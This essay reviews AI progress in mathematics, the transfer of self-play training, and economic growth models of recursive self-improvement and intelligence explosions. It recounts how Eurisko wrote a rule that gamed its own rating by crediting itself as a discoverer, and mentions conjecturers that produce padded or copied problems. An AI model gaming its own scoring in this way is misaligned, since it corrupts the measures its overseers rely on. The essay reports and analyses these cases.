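Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes do by trying many cases.

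This refutes any claim that AI cannot get past human level in mathematics. AlphaGo Zero did the same for Go, but skill at Go is limited by optimal play, while there are always more theorems to prove. Silver and Sutton had argued that a system trained to imitate people can't get beyond what people know. Models that began with human text have now gone beyond what people know, so either their later training added something or imitation can take a system further than Silver and Sutton thought.

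Practice on automatically marked problems might explain these systems' results, but so might larger networks trained on more text, or more computation per problem. To tell these explanations apart, a laboratory could give the same open problems to a model before and after its reinforcement learning, with equal computation. It could also publish what share of the practice problems the model wrote itself. That share matters most for judging the role of self-play, since a model can learn a great deal through reinforcement learning without writing any of its own problems.

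The proofs in OpenAI's results on 372 open problems, released on 6 October, show how much the models draw on human mathematics. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, and two papers that use it, in solutions to two very different problems. Sauer was stunned, and called the solutions "deeply creative". This reuse doesn't diminish the results, since mathematicians also apply old tricks in new places. But it means that these models, unlike AlphaZero, learned from human data.

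A list of successes also leaves out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite Terence Tao's complaint that companies often don't disclose how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. OpenAI's October release is better than most in one respect, because Leech and colleagues could put the number of problems posed at about 4,000, for a success rate of about 9%. Typical results took about three hours of ordinary computing, and almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to OpenAI's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

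To compare models under controlled conditions, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five of them the same 68 Erdős problems, all open in August 2026, with $300 to spend on each and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. This score isn't comparable to the 9% because Bloom picked the problems for interest and difficulty, and the models had to write their proofs in Lean. The test is useful because it can be repeated on later models.

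In djbinder's count, output accelerated sharply, from four problems a year to 32 in six months. That doesn't establish that improvement itself is accelerating, because it doesn't show that each gain made the next one come faster. The list is also finite, and at the present pace the other 68 problems would last only about 13 months.

### Questions, concepts and understanding

Some mathematicians think that counting solved problems misses the point of mathematics. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the geometer Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, considers a theorem in one of his unpublished papers his second-best result, although it was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should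 be true and finding definitions that made it simple to express. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book, and one helped him settle a well-known conjecture.

Bessis wrote this in April 2026, before the unit distance result. Results since then support his view of who chooses the questions. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come on problems Erdős had posed. The October and November results covered far more of mathematics, but the famous ones still answered questions people had asked. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Washington Post that for a mathematician a problem is part of a wider programme, whereas the models "don't have broader agendas".

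That is weaker evidence than it seems, because people gave the models their questions, and the models had no chance to show whether they could pose good ones themselves. Hubert and colleagues wrote that AlphaProof works within a fixed library of concepts, and they treated building new theories and acquiring mathematical taste as open research problems, not as things a machine can't do.

The evidence on concepts is more mixed. OpenAI's 199-page proof about the zeros to the right of 7/8 combines two existing methods and introduces a new sieve, a method for counting numbers by filtering out others. Four other papers in the same release cite it. Another major result in the release proves that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions, and it depends on two further papers from the release. The model was building on its own results, as mathematicians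 do when they develop a theory. But Leech and colleagues quote a verdict that the sieve paper contains "nothing much" that is original, and a new method for proving one theorem is less than the kind of language Bessis has in mind.

Understanding may be separate from either. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do all sorts of new things with them. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, but grants that people could leave the understanding to AI too. Students at the California Institute of Technology have already moved a contest in this direction. They had planned it for solving open problems with AI, but after thousands of people signed a letter of protest, they turned it into a search for new proofs of old results, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. One proof they want to improve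 fills more than 250 pages of a 1963 journal.

The choice of questions matters most in self-play. The leading systems have not yet needed a conjecturer that poses good problems, because mathematicians had already posed thousands. OpenAI could pose 4,000 at once. If models keep solving problems faster than people pose new ones, people or conjecturers will have to supply more. So far, conjecturers without a safeguard have drifted into producing padded or copied problems.

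Definitions would be a better test of Bessis's view than theorems. His own definitions spread because other mathematicians found them useful for work he had not planned. If mathematicians come to rely in the same way on a definition that an AI system introduced unprompted, it will be hard to argue that building concepts is a human job.

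## From better performance to faster improvement: transfer, AI research and growth models

AM, a program that Douglas Lenat completed in 1976 as a doctoral student at Stanford, produced mathematical definitions that nobody had asked for. It started with about 115 simple concepts, mostly to do with sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb for developing concepts and judging which were interesting. One rule was, roughly, to look at extreme cases. AM worked out the divisors of various numbers, looked for numbers with as few as possible, and arrived at the primes. It also conjectured that every number has only one factorisation into primes, and came up with Goldbach's conjecture, but it couldn't prove anything.

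Then AM's ideas got worse. Lenat first thought this was because its rules suited sets and it had no way to write new rules for numbers. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown added a deeper reason. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp and made new concepts by altering that program. Because Lisp is close to mathematics, a small change to a short definition often gave another meaningful one, but nearly every change to a long definition gave nonsense. Some of AM's apparent ability therefore came from Lisp, and that help faded as its concepts grew more complicated.

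Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was designed to address the first problem. It stored its rules in the same format as its concepts, so its rules could rewrite rules, including themselves. That makes it an early method-improving loop. Eurisko helped Lenat win a national tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget, in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat regularly reviewed its output and removed bad rules, and he credited the 1981 win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

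One of the rules Eurisko wrote quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever a conjecture scored well, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. To prevent this, he had to make part of the program inaccessible to its own rules. The padded theorems and copied targets of recent conjecturers are the same kind of failure, but Eurisko's faulty rule was part of the machinery for improvement.

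Eurisko stopped making progress for much the same reason as AM. Its rules were longer than AM's definitions, so random changes to them were even less likely to be useful. Useful changes would have become common again only if the rules were written in a vocabulary that made good ones short, and people had to supply that vocabulary. Lenat moved on to a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Good's argument depends on improvements making further improvements easier to find. Eurisko could change how it improved, but its changes didn't have that effect.

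### From games to reasoning

AlphaZero's skill did not transfer beyond its game because a network trained on chess boards can't process questions about anything else. Language models can process questions on many subjects, so self-play at games might in principle improve their general reasoning.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three zero-sum games, which were tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game. One model played both sides. Training rewarded only the result and included no mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues then measured the average score on eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge.

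| Starting model | Before | After self-play | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% | 1.4 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little training in answering questions. The last two had already received such training and gained far less. On the smallest Qwen model, three-card poker alone accounted for 9.4 of the 10.5 points. The game probably led the model to use methods it had already learned, such as going through cases one by one, since so small a game is unlikely to contain that much mathematics. Liu and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning, and it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the late games and 71% of the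 mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculation, which is central to poker, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

The matched opponent did matter. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. A model trained against random moves collapsed. Imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the smallest Qwen model's reasoning score to 39.7%, about half the gain from self-play.

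Nobody seems to have published a failed replication, but two later studies with better controls suggest that the gains are less specific to games than they first appeared. In *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 26 new games, and a second model programmed each one independently from the same rules as a check. A larger model then played these games and the three from SPIRAL against itself. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on records of the larger model's play raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5% to 62.5%, and the small model's own self-play added 2.4 points. So about seven eighths of the total gain came from copying a stronger model. With the same amount of data, training on records from SPIRAL's three games alone gave 60.6%, while training on the larger model's reasoning about subjects other than games gave 60.8%.

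Transfer grew with the number of kinds of game, which suggests that variety helps transfer more than depth in any one game. That would fit AlphaZero, which had depth but no variety.

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether AlphaZero's kind of knowledge carries over to other tasks. They trained MuZero-style programs on four board games, turned the records of their searches into written explanations of why one move was better than another, and used these to train language models. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. But when a simple program that followed fixed rules and did no search supplied the moves and explanations, the score still rose to 33.9%, nearly four fifths of the gain. A larger Qwen model that reasons at length before answering went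 from 74.9% to 75.0%, and a Llama model fell from 19.5% to 19.2%.

The strongest models gained little in both SPIRAL and the search experiments, which fits Chae and colleagues' finding that self-play mostly makes existing ability easier to reach.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Transfer out of mathematics matters more to the argument about unlimited growth than transfer into it, and the results so far are mixed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics brought modest but consistent gains on mathematics tests outside the training set. The gains did not readily extend to code, science or logic, and the largest models, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at a type of logic puzzle as training went on. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models that other groups had trained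 on mathematics and found that only some of them also improved in other subjects.

That variation is a reason not to assume that mathematical training never helps elsewhere. Whether it does seems to depend on the training method and the starting model. But premise 5 requires transfer to the design of better learning methods, which none of these studies tested. A direct test would give a model the same research task, such as improving a small training program on a fixed budget, before and after self-play in mathematics, and then compare the models that the two resulting programs produce.

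### Faster algorithms for training AI

A mathematical discovery could also improve AI more directly, without the model becoming a better researcher. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A system that finds a faster way to multiply them could speed up the training of its own successor.

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method to blocks within blocks reduces the count for 4×4 matrices from 64 to 49. For n×n matrices, the number of operations grows roughly as n^2.81 instead of n³. In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for such methods into a one-player game and trained AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero, to play it. Each move stands for one multiplication, and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible.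 AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

In AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 system, a language model proposes changes to a program, a computer scores each version, and the best ones become the starting points for more changes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known matrix multiplication method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14. It also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

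AlphaEvolve made a more modest contribution to AI training by finding a better way to split large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. DeepMind reported that this sped up an important routine in Gemini's training by 23% and shortened the training overall by 1%. Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so this was a real feedback loop in which an AI system sped up the training of its own successor.

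The size of the saving shows why closing the loop isn't enough. If "23% faster" means that the routine did 1.23 times as much work per second, a 1% saving implies that it took up only about 5% of training time, so making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5%. Halving training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. DeepMind called such gains moderate and said that each trip around the loop took months. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that saving effort at one stage of research needn't shorten the whole cycle.

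For decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication, from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) recounts how AI settled the value at 9/4, so that multiplying two very large n×n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. OpenAI published the faster method in October 2026, and outside researchers have since proved it again independently. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the matching lower bound, with the exponent formalised in Lean.

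AI made rapid progress on this problem and then proved that no more was possible. That limit corresponds to perfect play in Hex. Mathematics as a whole has no last theorem, but progress on a particular problem can end, and training AI depends on progress on particular problems. The limit applies only to the exponent, which describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices. Methods with the lowest exponents have usually had too much overhead to be useful at practical sizes, and engineers can keep finding savings like AlphaEvolve's without lowering the exponent.

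### AI systems doing AI research

Most of the present feedback from AI to AI research comes from models that write code and run experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect the evidence, much of which comes from the companies themselves:

- Researchers at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In a survey of technical workers by the evaluation group METR, the estimates ran from 1.4 to 2 times.
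- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In a comparison of research decisions, the same Claude model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
- The share of OpenAI's research computing that went to internal coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

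These figures all point upwards, but they measure different things. Counting lines of code doesn't measure research results, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In tests of AI research, models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but the models usually failed at complicated debugging.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. They treat it as a chain. More capable AI raises the amount of effective research, more research improves algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of the links:

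return to research × (extra research per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They measure capability with an index that combines many tests, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. Algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so they put the return to research at 1. They take the last factor to be 6.5, so the middle factor must exceed 1/6.5, which means each point on the index must add about 15% more research. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, which is probably too generous, it rose about 9% per point.

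On those numbers the loop falls short of the threshold, but this conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure in their formula and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues also think the middle factor is increasing, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did.

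For AlphaZero the product is zero, because a stronger chess player adds nothing to research on learning methods.

Fast progress alone is poor evidence of feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proposes a model in which better researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Whether progress is self-amplifying depends on a ratio, like the reproduction number of a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. Improvements that companies share can also push the whole field above the threshold for self-amplification when no single company is above it, so looking at one laboratory could miss the effect.

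*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from September 2026, gives the most cautious summary of the experiments. It concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It does not find that anyone has established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### The growth equation

Economists usually describe such feedback with one equation. Let A be the capability of an AI system, however one measures it, and t be time. Then

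dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the speed of improvement, k is a constant, and r determines how strongly present capability affects that speed. If r is 0, capability has no effect on the speed, and A grows by the same amount each year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. For any value of r, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

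| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | just under 2 years |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes half a year, the one after that a quarter, and so on. Under the equation, A passes every finite level within two years, which mathematicians call a singularity. No real system could do this, so the equation must stop applying by that point.

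The main force holding r down is that ideas get harder to find. Each discovery can be made only once, and people tend to make the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples from AI: researchers can remove duplicated text from training data, or correct the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data, but they can't collect the same gain twice. A standard equation for research, due to the economist Charles Jones, has two exponents for this:

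dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. In that case, with a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

Suppose instead that AI systems do the research and that A measures how efficiently they use computing power. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L is proportional to A. The exponents add up to r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty, which happens when λ is greater than β.

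Progress can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses "recursive gain" only for cases where a system helps build a successor that needs less work for a comparable further improvement, or gets a larger improvement from the same resources. Progress can speed up without this gain if the amount of work done per year grows fast enough. Sharing results and adding researchers have had that effect throughout the history of science.

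### A worked value of r, and why it misleads

The learning curves for Hex allow r to be calculated for a real self-play system. The calculation is only an illustration, and it applies to the part of the curve where a program is still improving, before it reaches perfect play.

AlphaZero-style programs gained 510 Elo for every tenfold increase in total computation. If the hardware stays the same, total computation is proportional to time, so

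Elo = 510 × log₁₀(t) + constant

Going from one month to ten months of training adds 510 points, and the next 510 points take another 90 months. Now measure the same program by its strength S = 10^(Elo/400), which is proportional to its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Since 510/400 is 1.275, strength grows as t^1.28. Its rate of growth is then proportional to t^0.28, and writing t in terms of S gives

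dS/dt = k × S^0.22

So r is about 0.22, and each doubling of strength takes about 1.7 times as long as the last.

A steeper slope raises r but cannot bring it to 1 as long as Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of computation and the hardware stays fixed. Under those conditions, strength grows as some power p of time, and r is 1 − 1/p. The refitted line for Hex, with 600 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation, gives an r of 0.33, and the 220 points measured for Connect Four and Pentago give −0.8.

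But r depends on what A stands for. Here is the same training run on four scales.

| Measure (illustration) | Growth over time | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | logarithm of t | falls as 10^(−Elo/510) |
| Strength S | t^1.28 | r ≈ 0.22 |
| S to the tenth power | t^12.8 | r ≈ 0.92 |
| e to the power S | faster than any exponential | A × (log A)^0.22, times a constant |

Every row describes the same program. Its progress keeps slowing on the Elo scale and outpaces every exponential on the last scale. On the scale of strength itself, each extra unit comes sooner than the one before, but each doubling comes later. Whether each gain makes the next one come faster thus depends on which gains count as the same size. A gain of 100 Elo always multiplies strength by the same factor, so testing whether each 100 points takes less time than the last is the same as testing whether r for strength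 is above 1.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if two measures always grow without bound together, a change of scale from one to the other can't create or remove a singularity. None of the rows above has a singularity, because the program's strength is finite at every moment, and so is anything calculated from it in these ways. The exceptions are measures that become infinite when performance becomes perfect. For example, the average time between mistakes goes to infinity when a system stops making mistakes, although its accuracy has only reached 100%.

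A more basic reason not to use 0.22 as an estimate for AI in general is that it describes progress along one learning curve, with one method, on fixed hardware. A system that improves its method moves to a different curve, with its own slope and starting point. When Braun trained chess programs, the large gains came from changes of method that a person made. Estimating r for a system that changes its own methods requires knowing how much a gain in capability improves the next method it finds. AlphaZero did not search for new methods, so its learning curve, including the flattening, is not evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

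### Growth without a singularity, and the time for one round

Ord shows that growth can be faster than every exponential without ending in a singularity. The equation dA/dt = k × A^r produces a singularity when r > 1 because it uses a power of A. If the speed of improvement is A × log A instead, A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but still finite at every date.

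In a continuous equation, growth of this kind occurs only in a narrow range of cases. It becomes the normal case once the model accounts for improvement coming in rounds, since each system must be trained before it can contribute to the next. If each round takes some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. A therefore can't become infinite by any given date, however quickly the gains per round increase.

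A singularity therefore requires the rounds to get shorter, quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. In a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, for a total of four years. If the rounds instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, and there is no singularity however much A grows in each round. When the rounds do shrink quickly enough, even tiny gains are enough for a singularity, provided that they add up without limit.

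Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can shrink towards zero. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the time to train a leading model at about three months. At that pace, there would be 40 rounds in ten years. If each round doubled A, it would end up about a trillion times as high, which is worrying even though the growth is only exponential. Ord expects any explosion to begin with human-paced growth. Rounds would then get shorter, and growth would outpace an exponential. Once the rounds couldn't shrink further, growth would settle into a faster but steady exponential, and eventually it would plateau. He also stresses that an acceleration could be dangerous even if its mathematics were ordinary. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

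In practice, self-play and AI research differ in how long each round takes. A self-play program can play a game in seconds and update its network soon afterwards, while testing a new training method takes a whole training run. Ord argues that the shortest loops, such as an agent rewriting the instructions around a fixed model, would soon stop producing gains because they change so little of the system.

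His analysis also implies that measurements alone can't settle whether growth ends in a singularity, because that depends on the entire future relationship between capability and speed, and researchers can observe only part of it. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither is decisive without an assumption about how the relationship continues.

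### The case for r above 1, and the limits of computing power

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, writing for the research group Forethought, make the best-known quantitative case that AI research could accelerate. They ask how many times the output of research doubles when its input doubles. If it doubles more than once, more than twice as much research goes into the next doubling, which therefore arrives sooner. The number of doublings is λ/β, so this condition is the same as λ being greater than β.

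For software alone, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The corresponding r depends on λ. If λ is 0.6, a value chosen here for illustration, 1.2 doublings give an r of 1.1, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. With 0.4 doublings, r is 0.1 and each doubling takes nearly twice as long as the last, while with 3.6, r is about 1.4 and each takes about three quarters as long. Forethought therefore puts the chance that software progress alone would accelerate at only about 50%.

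Forethought is more confident that slower loops would accelerate. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% if AI also designed better chips, and at about 90% if robots built the chip factories too. These loops take much longer to complete because new factories take years to build. Forethought also estimates that software could become roughly a trillion times more efficient before it approached physical limits, which would leave a lot of room for any acceleration to continue. All these figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation, and Forethought calls several of the figures very rough.

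The main objection is that research needs computing power as well as thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. If the number of chips stayed the same, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas.

How much limited computing power would slow AI research depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this with two models and got opposite answers. In the first, researchers and computing power could largely replace each other, which would leave acceleration possible. The second accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments and found that extra researchers would be useless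 without more computing power. The data were too limited to decide between the models.

Another objection, from Tadepalli, is that the usual models count research in interchangeable units, which implies that enough first-year students could replace any great scientist. He therefore separates efficiency (how much AI research a chip can do) from capability (which research tasks AI can do at all), and finds that acceleration requires returns above 1 on both. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and do less of each.

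His central estimate for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, and his estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew values from the plausible ranges, progress accelerated 49% of the time, close to Forethought's rough figure. It never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but accelerated 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli therefore wants companies to publish better data on efficiency before anything else. His model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, and leaves out what they would need for experiments and training, so it doesn't address the objection about chips.

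The kind of research that AI speeds up may matter as much as the amount. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow abilities where a computer can easily check the results, such as software, games and mathematics, than across the board. If overall progress also depends on parts of AI research that are slow and hard to check, those parts would increasingly limit it, and a burst of improvement elsewhere would fade. Acceleration would therefore probably appear first in the fields where self-play works best, but acceleration in those fields would also be the weakest evidence about the rest of AI research.
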